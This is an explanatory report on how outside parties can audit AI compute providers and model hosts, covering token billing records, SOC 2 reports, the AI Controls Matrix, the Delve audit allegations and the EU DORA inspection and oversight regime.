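# Auditing AI compute providers: the logs, prices and access terms an outside party can check

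## What an audit of an AI compute provider would ask

An AI compute provider is a company that rents out the specialised chips AI runs on, or uses chips it controls to serve AI models to customers. Most organisations that use AI, including some of the best-known AI developers, depend on at least one such company. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

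The company that runs the chips also tends to keep the records. It logs what ran and when, counts the usage it charges for, and decides which customers keep their access. A customer who suspects a mistake in any of this has to start from the provider's own information. Investors in a public company have a similar problem with its accounts and rely on auditors to deal with it. What an auditor of a compute provider would need to examine depends first on where the evidence is.

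### The path of one request

Several companies may stand between a chip and the person who types a question. A chip owner buys the hardware. A cloud provider houses chips in data centres and rents them out over the internet. A model host runs an AI model on these chips and sells the model's answers, and a reseller gives customers access to many hosts through one account. A single company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, owns chips, rents them out and serves its own models. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map the dealings of about 9,700 organisations, and describes the result as more a network than a chain. The map has gaps because companies do not publish every deal.

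Some known compute deals involve several companies. Apollo (2026), an investment firm, announced that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing for another fund, which was buying $5.4 billion of data-centre equipment, including Nvidia chips, and leasing it to a subsidiary of the AI developer xAI. An investment fund therefore owns chips that an AI company uses. Reuters' *CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI* (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that CoreWeave would supply capacity to Google's cloud unit, which would resell it to OpenAI. OpenAI publishes a list of its suppliers and had added Google Cloud by July 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI adds Google Cloud as supplier to meet AI compute demands* (2025). Customers cannot tell from the list whose chips answered a particular question.

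A small law firm might use software that asks a language model to summarize a contract. The software sends the request to a reseller, which picks a host and passes the text along. The firm can keep its own copies of the contract, the instruction and the answer, and record the time.

The reseller mostly keeps counts. OpenRouter, one such reseller, stores the token count and response time for every request, but by default it does not store the text. It makes exceptions when the customer opts in, when its screening flags possible child sexual abuse material, and for certain hosts that retain text to prevent abuse. According to OpenRouter's help pages, customers cannot have their activity logs deleted. Cloudflare, which runs a gateway between customers and model hosts, offers a setting that stops it from storing the text, but it still logs the token counts, model, cost and duration.

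A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. Language models read and write in tokens, and model hosts usually charge per token.

The host splits the contract into tokens, runs the model and returns the summary with a usage record. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists input tokens, output tokens and, where relevant, reasoning tokens in that record. A model generates reasoning tokens before its answer, and customers often cannot see them. The host bills from this record and keeps a copy. Whether it also keeps the contract depends on its policy. OpenRouter sorts the hosts it works with into three tiers. Some do not routinely store text after processing, an arrangement known as zero data retention. Others may keep it solely to prevent abuse, and the rest keep it for a stated period and may train on it.

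If the host rents its chips, the cloud provider commonly charges by the hour for each chip used, with separate charges for storage and network traffic (*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026). *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains that cloud providers routinely keep usage records for billing, managing capacity and tracking the service levels they have promised. Those records can show which account used which machines and for how long, but they will not ordinarily identify the law firm, whose summary used a small fraction of a chip-hour that was probably shared with other customers' requests. The chip owner, if it is a separate company, may have little more than a lease, an inventory and a record of rent paid.

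Five parties therefore hold the evidence about one summary, and the unit changes from tokens to chip-hours to rent along the supply chain. To check whether a host's token bills were plausible given the chips it rented, an auditor would need records from at least two companies. The law firm has a contract with the reseller and quite possibly with nobody else.

### Audits and the people who carry them out

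ISO (2026), the international standards body, defines an audit in its auditing guidelines as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining objective evidence and judging how far a set of requirements is met. The auditor carries out this process, the auditee is all or part of the organisation being audited, and the audit client is whoever requested the audit. An auditor cannot check whether a provider treats its customers fairly until someone has written down what fairness requires, such as thirty days' notice before a price rise.

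Assurance is the confidence an auditor's conclusion gives the people who rely on it. *The five elements*, from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes assurance as involving three parties: the practitioner who gives the conclusion, the party responsible for the information, and the intended users. Auditors commonly distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. Limited assurance means roughly that the auditor looked for a while and found nothing wrong. Reasonable assurance takes more work and supports more confidence, though not certainty.

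In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a finer scale with four levels. They wrote it for audits of companies that develop the most capable models and exclude companies that only run models built by others, but the levels would make sense for a compute provider too. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks or months and largely trust the company's formal statements. At the second, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but a determined company could still deceive them. The upper two levels are meant to catch deception through continuous access and, at the top level, signed evidence from the hardware. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged neither level feasible yet. Their rough cost estimates start at $300,000 for the lowest level and reach several million dollars a year for the upper two.

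The scope of an audit also depends on who the auditor works for. In what ISO calls a second-party audit, the customer sends an auditor, who can ask the questions the customer cares about but can see only what the contract or the law entitles the customer to see.

More often the provider hires an accounting firm and gives the report to its customers. A familiar example is the SOC 2 report, which covers a service company's controls over security and sometimes other subjects. One examination can serve thousands of customers, but the provider pays the auditor and helps decide what the audit covers. Brundage and colleagues would require audits at the third level of their scale to be funded by someone other than the company being audited.

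A regulator depends less on the provider's consent than an independent auditing firm does, because the law may let the regulator demand documents. This difference matters when auditing compute providers, but ISO classes audits by either as third-party audits. A regulator's remit may be narrow, however, and customers may never see what it finds.

Independent researchers typically buy access like any other customer and measure the service they receive. Writers disagree on whether this counts as auditing. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, count researchers and civil-society groups among external auditors, while *Frontier AI Auditing* reserves the word for work with deep access to non-public information. "Test" is the safer word for their work. Researchers can expose a provider's false claim without its permission, but they cannot inspect its logs.

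### Custody, verifiability, contestability

A customer's worries about a provider fit fairly well under three headings, which separate problems that have different remedies. The headings do not come from an auditing standard, and other people would group the worries differently.

Custody concerns who physically and legally holds the data, the encryption keys, the records and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that define the model). Whoever holds these things may be able to read, alter, delete or withhold them. A patient's medical file, for example, is about the patient, but the clinic holds it and can mislay it or be slow to hand over a copy. With computers, someone can possess the machine without being able to read what is on it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes trusted execution environments, sealed areas within a processor that shield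 code and data even from the hardware's owner.

A claim is verifiable if someone other than the provider can check it against evidence the provider could not have made up unnoticed. This test is stricter than the one in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which calls a claim verifiable if it is falsifiable and people can bring evidence and argument to bear on whether it is true. Under that definition, the provider's own records would count as some evidence, even if nobody else could confirm them. Verma and colleagues distinguish transparency, the availability of information about a system, from auditability, the capacity for independent evaluation. A provider can publish a great deal of information that nobody outside is able to check.

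Contestability is whether a customer can challenge a decision effectively. (Economists use the word differently, for a market open to new rivals.) A parking fine shows what this involves. The ticket on the windscreen gives the driver notice of the fine and the reasons for it, which are the rule and the time. The driver can ask to see the evidence, such as the warden's photograph. An adjudicator who does not work for the council hears the appeal and can provide a remedy by cancelling the fine. The remedy also has to come in time. If the council towed the car, a refund six weeks later does little for someone who needed the car to get to work.

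The same five parts apply when a provider suspends an account or rejects a complaint about a bill. Access to the evidence is probably the hardest to arrange, because a provider that suspects fraud has a fair reason to keep its detection methods from the suspect. An independent reviewer can examine the evidence without passing it on, so the decision can still be checked if the provider won't show the evidence to the customer. Time is the easiest part to overlook, but a business whose product runs on someone else's model can lose customers within days of being cut off. Redress does appear in the literature on AI audits. Verma and colleagues quote the EU's expert group on AI, which in 2019 asked for "adequate and accessible redress" in the same passage as auditability.

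A provider can do well on one part of an audit and badly on another. A customer might hold all its own data and keys but be unable to check the bill, or might prove an overcharge but find that nobody is obliged to consider the complaint. Sometimes the aims conflict. If a host deletes every prompt, it reduces the custody problem, but an auditor can no longer use the text to recount the tokens unless the customer kept a copy.

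### How far the provider controls the evidence

The table orders five kinds of evidence by how easily the provider could have shaped them, starting with the kind it controls most. Each kind is applied to the same claim, that a certain answer took 900 tokens.

| Kind of evidence | What it would be in this case | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's statement | A help page explaining that the company bills the tokens its model produces | The page is wrong |
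| The provider's records | A usage record for the request, showing 900 | Someone altered the entry, or the software miscounted |
| An auditor's test of the provider's controls | An accounting firm's check on who can change the counting software, and on whether managers approved a sample of changes | The fault lies outside the sample, or staff misled the auditor |
| The customer's own measurement | A count of the tokens in the answer the customer received | The bill includes tokens the customer never saw |
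| Evidence tied to hardware or to running the job again | A statement signed by the chip about which software it is running (an attestation), or a second run of the same request by someone else | The hardware has a flaw, or the second run used a different model or settings |

This order follows ordinary audit practice. *AS 1105* is the audit evidence standard of the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company. Evidence that auditors obtain directly is likewise more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly, and a company's own information is more reliable when its controls over that information work. Asking the staff is never enough by itself to show that a control is effective. More evidence does not make up for poor quality, so collecting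 more entries from a faulty counter does not make the record more reliable.

The same standard distinguishes recalculation from reperformance. If a provider charges $10 per million tokens and bills for 900 tokens, recalculation confirms that 900 tokens cost $0.009. Reperformance means counting the tokens again. If there were only 600, the correct charge was $0.006, and recalculation alone would have missed the 50% overcharge.

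A cryptographic hash can take records partly out of the provider's control. It is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and the calculation is designed so that nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same one. A customer who holds today's hash of a log can check next year whether anyone has edited the log since, but not whether its entries were true in the first place.

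The table's order is approximate. The PCAOB warns that people may carry out a procedure differently when someone is watching, and a provider that recognises a tester could likewise give the tester better service than other customers. Evidence that the provider cannot alter may also be irrelevant to the question. If a host promises to delete a contract, no outside measurement can show that no copy remains, so an auditor's examination of the deletion process, though only third in the table, may be the best evidence available. Better tools for the last row are still in development. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed both verifying computing workloads and verifiable audits as unsolved, and in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed attestation by AI chips, at the standard a regulator would need, as needing more research and development.

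## SOC 2 reports and cloud control catalogues: what existing audits cover

Cloud companies already pay for many audits. Many of these belong in the middle row of that table, where an accounting firm tests the provider's controls. A control is a rule or mechanism that keeps something from going wrong, such as a rule that a second engineer must approve every change to the billing software. The SOC 2 report is the best-known audit of this kind. Security specialists also publish catalogues of controls, some now written for AI, that auditors can check item by item. SOC 2 reports and these catalogues were created out of concern for security, and they only partly cover billing.

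### How an accounting firm produces a SOC 2 report

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules for SOC 2. Managers at the company under audit first write a description of the system they want the auditor to examine, which for a model host might be the service that receives customers' requests and returns answers. They also sign an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls in it are well designed and work. The finished package contains these two documents and the auditor's report, according to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a witness's written statement on the US Department of Labor's website.

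The managers also choose the subjects. The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) defines five categories:

- Security: whether the company protects its systems and information against unauthorised access, disclosure and damage.
- Availability: whether customers can reach and use the service. The category sets no minimum performance, so a slow service can still meet it.
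- Processing integrity: whether the system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised.
- Confidentiality: whether the company protects information it has agreed to restrict, such as trade secrets, until it disposes of it.
- Privacy: how the company collects, uses, keeps, discloses and deletes personal information.

Under the AICPA's text, an auditor may report on any of the five SOC 2 categories, alone or in combination. A set of common criteria applies whichever categories the company picks, and the security category consists only of those criteria, so every report in effect covers security. Guides to SOC 2 commonly call security compulsory and the other four categories optional. Colby explained in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (2023) that a 2022 revision updated the accompanying guidance but not the criteria. The software company OneTrust (2025)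 chose security, availability and confidentiality for its report.

A SOC 2 auditor measures a company's controls against the company's own promises. Many of the criteria include the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives", and those objectives are the company's commitments to customers and the requirements that follow from them. The auditor therefore has little to test if the company has made few commitments. Commitments usually appear in contracts, service level agreements or public statements such as a privacy notice.

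A type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date. The auditor might confirm that on 30 June the host had a rule requiring approval of software changes, and that the rule would work if staff followed it. A type 2 report covers a period, and the auditor also tests whether staff followed the rule. OneTrust's period ran from October 2024 to the end of September 2025. A type 1 report is of limited use to a customer worried about how a provider behaves from day to day.

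Auditors usually test controls over a period by sampling. Suppose the host's engineers changed the software 1,200 times in a year. The auditor obtains the full list, picks perhaps 25 changes and looks for an approval dated before each release. If one has no approval, the auditor records an exception. Open Exam Prep's *17.4 Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls*, a study guide for accountants, lists what the auditor then weighs, including the cause of the exception, how often it happened and how much it affects the criterion. One missing approval may not change the overall opinion, but a pattern of them could lead the auditor to qualify it. A report with an unqualified opinion is called "clean", though it can still list several exceptions.

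In a type 2 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company's description of its system is fair, whether the controls were suitably designed, and whether they worked throughout the period. The controls need only have worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that the company kept its commitments. The auditor gives no opinion on any single transaction.

SOC 2 reports are not public. According to the same comparison, only readers who know enough about the system may use them, such as customers, prospective customers, business partners and regulators. A company that wants a report for its website can commission a SOC 3 report, which contains the auditor's opinion but not the detailed tests and results.

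SOC 1 reports and their international counterpart, ISAE 3402 reports, are easy to confuse with SOC 2 reports. They cover controls that matter to customers' own financial statements, such as the controls at a company that runs other firms' payrolls. A separate standard, ISA 402, governs how a customer's financial auditor uses such evidence. A host that only sells tokens and sends an invoice is probably not keeping its customer's books, so a SOC 1 report will not usually show whether the host counted the tokens correctly.

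### Subcontractors and the customer's own duties

A model host that rents its chips depends on controls that a subcontractor runs. The host's managers can choose between two ways of treating those controls in a SOC 2 report. Under the inclusive method, the system description and the auditor's tests cover the subcontractor's relevant controls. Under the carve-out method, the description lists the subcontractor's services and the kinds of controls it should have, but the audit excludes the subcontractor's actual controls.

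The cloud services company ANS (2025) used a carve-out for Microsoft Azure, which hosts its systems. According to the report, ANS can meet its commitments only if suitable controls also work at Azure, but the description does not disclose Azure's actual controls, so a reader has to get Azure's own report to learn about them. For the contract summary described earlier, this could mean collecting reports from the reseller, the host and the cloud provider, each covering a different period and set of categories. The law firm is not a direct customer of all three, so some of them may not send it a report.

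The ANS report also assumes that customers run certain controls themselves. A model host's report would typically assume that customers guard their access keys, the secret codes that identify them when they send a request. If someone steals a key and runs up charges, the usage on the bill is real, and the host's controls may all have worked as described. Customers who skip this part of a report can easily overestimate what the auditor's opinion covers.

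### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, publishes catalogues of controls that any auditor can use. Its AI Controls Matrix covers AI systems. In June 2026 the Alliance released auditing guidelines for version 1.1 of the matrix, with separate sets for cloud providers, model providers and AI customers. Each entry states a control and lists steps for the auditor. Many of the steps come from the Alliance's older catalogue for cloud computing.

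The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) covers logs in detail. Auditors check that the provider gives customers access to their relevant logs or a secure way to export them. They look for write-once or append-only storage "where feasible", meaning staff can add entries but not change old ones. They confirm that the provider records who reads the logs, that its engineers have no standing access to a particular customer's logs without approval, and that it keeps logs for as long as its contracts require. They also sample the records for missing entries and signs of tampering.

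An audit like this would answer many questions about custody, but it would help less if a customer distrusts the provider itself. In one step, the auditor confirms that nobody can disable or modify logs without "elevated administrative approval", so senior staff may still be able to. The entry on protecting logs also has no step for giving customers a hash of the log, which would let them detect later changes themselves. They would have to rely on the auditor, who sees the logs only at intervals.

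Under the cloud provider version of the guidelines, auditors check that the provider commissions an independent assessment at least once a year and that senior managers oversee that independence. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), auditors collect outside reports, with type 2 SOC 2 reports listed as the first example, and confirm that the scope includes the systems used to train and deploy models. They also check whether the provider fixed the problems that earlier auditors found. Checking the scope is useful because a company could easily have a report on its office software but none on the machines that serve its models. But an auditor who follows these steps may still be relying on a SOC 2 report, with any weaknesses that report has.

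Two entries in the cloud provider version involve billing. Under clock synchronisation, auditors confirm that timestamps are accurate enough for customer billing, which matters when a provider charges by the hour. Under privileged access, they check that the staff who allocate machines don't also run billing, a standard protection against fraud. Auditors don't compare a bill with the usage behind it in either step. The first twelve logging controls contain no steps on a provider's prices or how it handles customers who dispute them.

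### A clean report and a doubtful bill

Suppose a model host bills a company for 50 million tokens in July, but the company estimates from its own records that it used about 35 million. Some of the difference may be reasoning tokens, which the company cannot count because it cannot see them. The company complains, and the host responds by sending a clean SOC 2 type 2 report.

Processing integrity is the category that could help. All five of its criteria could apply to a token meter, and the right-hand column shows how an auditor might apply each one.

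| Criterion | Subject | Application to the July bill |
|---|---|---|
| PI1.1 | Clear definitions of the data and the service | The host tells customers what counts as a billable token |
| PI1.2 | Complete and accurate inputs | The meter records every request once, under the right account |
| PI1.3 | Accurate processing, with errors found and corrected | The software counts correctly, and staff notice when it double-counts |
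| PI1.4 | Complete and accurate output | The usage record and the invoice match the count |
| PI1.5 | Complete and accurate storage | The host keeps the July records intact while the complaint is open |

The guidance under PI1.1 is close to what the customer needs. When a company supplies data as part of a service, the guidance calls for a definition of the data that includes the unit and accuracy of measurement. However, the AICPA does not require an auditor to assess every point in the guidance.

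A SOC 2 report may not cover usage metering. The host may have left out processing integrity, as OneTrust did. If the host included it, the description may still cover only the system that produces answers, not the one that produces bills. The AICPA notes that auditors usually examine processing integrity for a particular system or function because companies run so many. The host may also send its usage data to an outside billing company and carve that company out of the report. Since the auditor tests against the host's commitments, it also matters whether the host explicitly promised accurate metering.

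Even a report that covers the meter would not show whether the July bill was correct. The auditor would have tested whether staff reviewed changes to the counting software and followed up error alerts, probably on a sample, in a period that may have ended before July. A good result makes a widespread fault less likely but is weak evidence about any one account. The customer wants to know whether the company complied with the contract, and auditors do not generally use these criteria to report on that. The privacy category includes procedures for complaints and disputes, but only those about personal information.

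An agreed-upon procedures engagement, covered by the same rulebook, is a better tool. The parties specify what the accountant will do, and the accountant reports the results without giving an opinion. The customer and host could agree that an accountant will take 500 of the July requests, recount the tokens, including the hidden ones, from the host's stored records, and list every difference. The host would have to cooperate and to have kept the text. EU banks and insurers have legal backing for inspecting their cloud providers, but most customers would need a contract clause or strong bargaining power.

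### Who pays the auditor

A provider that pays for its own audit can choose another firm next year, so an auditor who reports many exceptions risks losing the client. The practical argument for this arrangement is that thousands of customers could hardly each send their own auditor. Financial audits of public companies work in much the same way, except that the PCAOB oversees the auditors.

Software vendors have made this old problem worse. Dozens now sell tools that collect SOC 2 evidence automatically, and some refer their customers to accounting firms or sell the examination as part of a package. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (February 2026), accountants complained that vendors promise results in weeks or even hours. One said that some firms' reports were identical except for the client's logo. They also worried that rushed auditors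 might take the client's word instead of testing it. The vendors argue that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible. The accountants who complained work for firms that compete with the cheap examinations, and the magazine belongs to their profession, so both have an interest in the matter. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), which compares the market to the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, is a press release from another interested firm.

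The accounting profession responds to the objection that clients pay their own auditors mainly by pointing to its code of ethics. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* explains that auditors must set their own fees, must not let a tool vendor dictate deadlines or the scope of their work, and must decline or drop an engagement if they cannot protect their independence. These rules address pressure from vendors, but the client still pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose that someone else fund the more demanding audits of AI developers.

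Critics also object that the company chooses the scope and that readers have to trust an opinion on evidence they never see. Accountants fairly reply that the report states which system, categories and period it covers, so a careful reader can spot a gap. KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, advises readers to judge the scope, the rigour of the testing and the findings. A large customer that finds processing integrity missing can make its inclusion a condition of the contract, though a small one probably can't. A type 2 report gives more than an opinion, because it also describes each test and its result. But readers don't see the approval tickets or log entries that the auditor looked at, and a report based on invented ones could look perfectly normal.

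### The Delve allegations

In March 2026, an anonymous group of former customers accused Delve, a start-up that sold compliance software, of giving customers fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place. Writing as DeepDelver in *Delve*, the group also alleged that audit firms signed the resulting reports without doing independent work. It relied on a leaked spreadsheet. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, reported the group's claim that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

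Delve denied the allegations. It said that it does not issue compliance reports, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), and Inc. reported that it attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Development Corporate, a consultancy, wrote that Accorp, an audit firm drawn into the affair, had denied any affiliation with Delve. Several customers announced they were moving to rival products. Y Combinator, which had invested in Delve, asked the company to leave its start-up programme, citing a breakdown of trust in a statement quoted in Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*. Delve also faced a separate accusation of copying open-source software, so Y Combinator's request is weak evidence about the audits.

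The central claims come from anonymous accusers. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, found the claims specific enough to take seriously but had not verified them. Similar wording proves little by itself, because much of a SOC 2 report follows a set form. Identical tests and sample sizes at companies with different systems would be harder to explain. The AICPA says that examinations fail its professional standards when they are not designed around each client's risks and so produce identical reports and testing. If the tests and sample sizes were identical, Delve's explanation about templates would not clear the auditors who signed the reports.

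Other accountants are supposed to catch such failures through peer review, in which one firm examines another's work. Firms in the AICPA's programme are reviewed once every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). In May 2026 the AICPA warned reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Where the risk looks high, reviewers may now pick about five examinations led by different partners and compare them for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. A firm that does badly may have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review its finished work. This should make mass-produced reports easier to catch, but a firm reviewed in 2025 may not be reviewed again until 2028, and customers will be relying on its reports in the meantime.

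## The right of EU banks and insurers to inspect their cloud providers

Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and insurers in the EU to secure a right to inspect the companies that run their most important computer systems, so they don't have to settle for a report that their provider commissioned. This is probably the strongest audit right that ordinary cloud customers hold by law. DORA also covers risk management, incident reports and resilience tests, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Its purpose is to keep financial services running when technology fails, which affects what an inspector can expect to examine.

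### The audit clause

DORA requires banks to include certain terms in their contracts with technology providers, and a bank's right to enter a data centre comes from one of these terms. The European Union's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022) lists them. Every contract for technology services must, for example, state where the provider will process data and commit the provider to cooperate with the bank's regulators. The audit clause is compulsory only if the service supports a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the firm or interrupt its services. Processing card payments would normally qualify, unlike drafting the staff newsletter.

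Article 30(3)(e) describes the clause as a right to monitor the provider's performance on an ongoing basis. It has four parts:

- The bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator have "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". They may copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the provider's operations.
- The bank and the provider may agree on another level of assurance if an inspection would affect other clients' rights.
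- The provider must cooperate fully with on-site inspections and audits.
- The contract must provide for details of their scope, procedures and frequency.

No other contract term or company policy may limit the first right in practice. For example, a provider could not grant access in the contract and then use a policy on its website to restrict auditors to a slide presentation in a meeting room.

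The second part is more open to dispute. Cloud customers share machines, so an inspector with free access might see another company's data. The provider can reasonably offer a substitute for inspecting the shared systems, such as a SOC 2 report, but cannot impose it without the bank's agreement. Most systems in a public cloud are shared, so a bank that agrees too readily could give up much of its right to inspect.

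The right to copy records is narrower than the right to inspect them. A bank's auditors might read a usage log on a provider's screen but have no clear right to copy it unless the log counts as critical to the provider's operations. Not having a copy could matter in a dispute over a bill.

The European Union makes an exception for microenterprises, the smallest financial firms. They may agree to hand their inspection rights to an independent third party, which they can then ask for information at any time. The provider appoints this third party, just as it chooses the auditor for a SOC 2 report.

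### Pooled audits

Few banks could inspect a large cloud company well. The European Central Bank's latest review found that 92% of lenders had weaknesses in their own technology (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). This is only indirect evidence, but a bank that struggles to secure its own systems will probably struggle to judge Amazon's. Customers of cloud software also often have little view of their providers' controls and dependencies (Liber, 2026, *Securing NIS2, DORA compliance in the cloud supply chain*).

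Separate inspections would also overwhelm the providers. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents for 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* from ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority. Those figures imply that DORA covers about 19,000 firms. If a tenth of them each inspected the same provider once a year, that provider would receive more than seven visits per working day.

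In a pooled audit, several firms that use the same provider appoint one team and share the cost. If an audit costs €600,000, sixty firms can pay €10,000 each for specialists none of them would hire alone. The customers choose and pay the auditor, which removes the main conflict of interest in a SOC 2 examination, where the provider does both.

DORA permits joint audits under Article 28(6). *DORA 252*, an answer from the EU's insurance and pensions authority (EIOPA) to a question submitted in July 2025, explains the conditions. The question concerned a technology provider owned entirely by financial firms that use it. The owners' general meeting would approve one audit company to carry out regular joint audits, and each firm would reserve its own audits for exceptional cases such as a major incident.

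EIOPA replied that firms may pool their audits, especially when several of them depend on the same provider. The auditors need enough expertise and independence. Each firm's board is still responsible for approving the auditor and for the frequency, scope and method of the audits. The firms may make these decisions through a joint procedure if it does not prevent any board from meeting its own obligations. Every firm must also keep the right to request changes to the audit clauses and to conduct its own audit.

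Pooling therefore saves money and labour, but a board still has to stay involved after joining. The firms also have to agree on a scope, and they will tend to choose subjects that concern them all, such as backups and data-centre security. A token meter would also be a good subject, because the same software probably counts tokens for every customer of a model host, so a fault in it could affect the whole pool. One bank's disputed July bill would be much less suitable, because the other fifty-nine firms have little reason to pay for the work and the bank may not want competitors to see its usage. That bank would have to use its individual right to inspect the provider, with the expense and work that pooling was meant to avoid.

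### Direct oversight of critical providers

Under DORA, the three European Supervisory Authorities (EIOPA, ESMA and the European Banking Authority) also oversee the most important technology providers directly, regardless of any bank's contract. In November 2025 they designated 19 providers as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. Mitratech's *What the First DORA Incident Report Establishes About Concentration Risk* also names Oracle, IBM and the data-centre company Equinix. Several companies that rent chips to leading AI developers are therefore already under oversight.

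To decide which technology providers were critical, the European Supervisory Authorities started from the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They considered how much damage a provider's failure would do, how important its financial customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical functions and how easily they could replace it. The Authorities' *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA): Oversight of critical third-party providers* (2025) divides these four factors into eleven criteria, six of them quantitative. A provider has six weeks to respond to the assessment. Companies left off the list of critical providers can apply to join it, for a fee.

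One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each provider, with a team that includes staff from national regulators. The providers pay fees that cover the full cost of this oversight. These fees threaten independence less than the fees a company pays its accounting firm, because the providers cannot switch to a more lenient overseer.

The overseers' guide describes a series of increasingly intrusive powers:

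| Power | What the overseers can do | If the provider does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request | Ask for information by a deadline | No penalty for a missed deadline, but any answer must be accurate |
| Request by decision | Demand information by a deadline | Penalty payments for a late or incomplete answer |
| General investigation | Examine and copy records, summon the provider's representatives, and request telephone and data traffic records | Penalty payments |
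| Inspection | Enter premises, seal records and examine systems | Penalty payments, and regulators may make financial firms end their contracts |
| Recommendation | Call for a change in the provider's practices | Public naming if the provider cannot justify its refusal; as a last resort, regulators may make firms suspend or end their use of the service |

The European Union's *Article 39 Inspections* (2022) sets the rules for inspections. Inspectors may enter any of the provider's business premises and seal rooms, books or records for as long as the inspection requires. Inspections cover all relevant systems, networks, devices and data that contribute to services for financial firms. The lead authority must give reasonable notice, except in an emergency or where notice would make the inspection ineffective. That exception is valuable because a provider with advance warning could hide problems.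 The provider can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the decision ordering the inspection.

If a provider opposes an inspection, the lead authority must warn it of the consequences. The most serious is that national regulators may require banks and insurers to end their contracts with it. The authorities designate a provider partly because its customers would find it hard to replace, so ordering hundreds of banks to leave could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent. Regulators would therefore probably hesitate to give that order. Pressure from customers may work better, since a provider that regulators have publicly named would have to explain itself to every financial customer.

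The overseers normally issue non-binding recommendations within three months of an inspection. These can cover security updates, encryption, subcontractors and the terms on which the provider serves financial firms. Before the overseers issue them, the provider has 30 days to show how they would affect its other customers. Simple fixes might take three to six months, and complex ones up to two years.

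The recommendations are also not public. The overseers send them to the provider and inform the regulators of its financial customers. The customers learn about the associated risks, so a bank may hear that its cloud provider has a weakness without seeing the evidence for it.

### The first year of oversight

Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported in January that the list included some EU subsidiaries but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. The same month, the European authorities signed a cooperation agreement with their British counterparts. Agreements with foreign regulators could matter a good deal for AI, because a European customer's request may well run on chips outside the EU.

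In June the authorities published their first report on major incidents. Almost a third of the incidents originated in failures at third parties, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). These third parties include other financial firms and infrastructure providers as well as technology companies, so the figure is not a count of cloud failures. Two thirds of the incidents caused little or no disruption to clients and transactions. The totals are rough because reporting practices still differ between countries and sectors. Financial firms supplied the reports themselves, so the figures are little guide to what an inspector would find inside a provider.

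Officials discussed the oversight regime at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026. Business Quarter's account of the event includes no inspection findings. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported the next day that authorities faced calls to act on poor patching (installing updates that fix security flaws) by large technology companies. The overseers can make recommendations on patching, but outsiders would not ordinarily learn whether they had done so, so a lack of published findings is weak evidence that the providers are doing well.

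The regime also covers only services to regulated financial firms. A small law firm that uses AI to summarise contracts may share a data centre with a bank and benefit if an inspection improves security there, but it cannot ask for an inspection or see the result.

### Model hosts and token bills

None of the 19 critical providers is a dedicated model developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Officials in Paris indicated that such companies were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework, according to Business Quarter, but there is no timetable.

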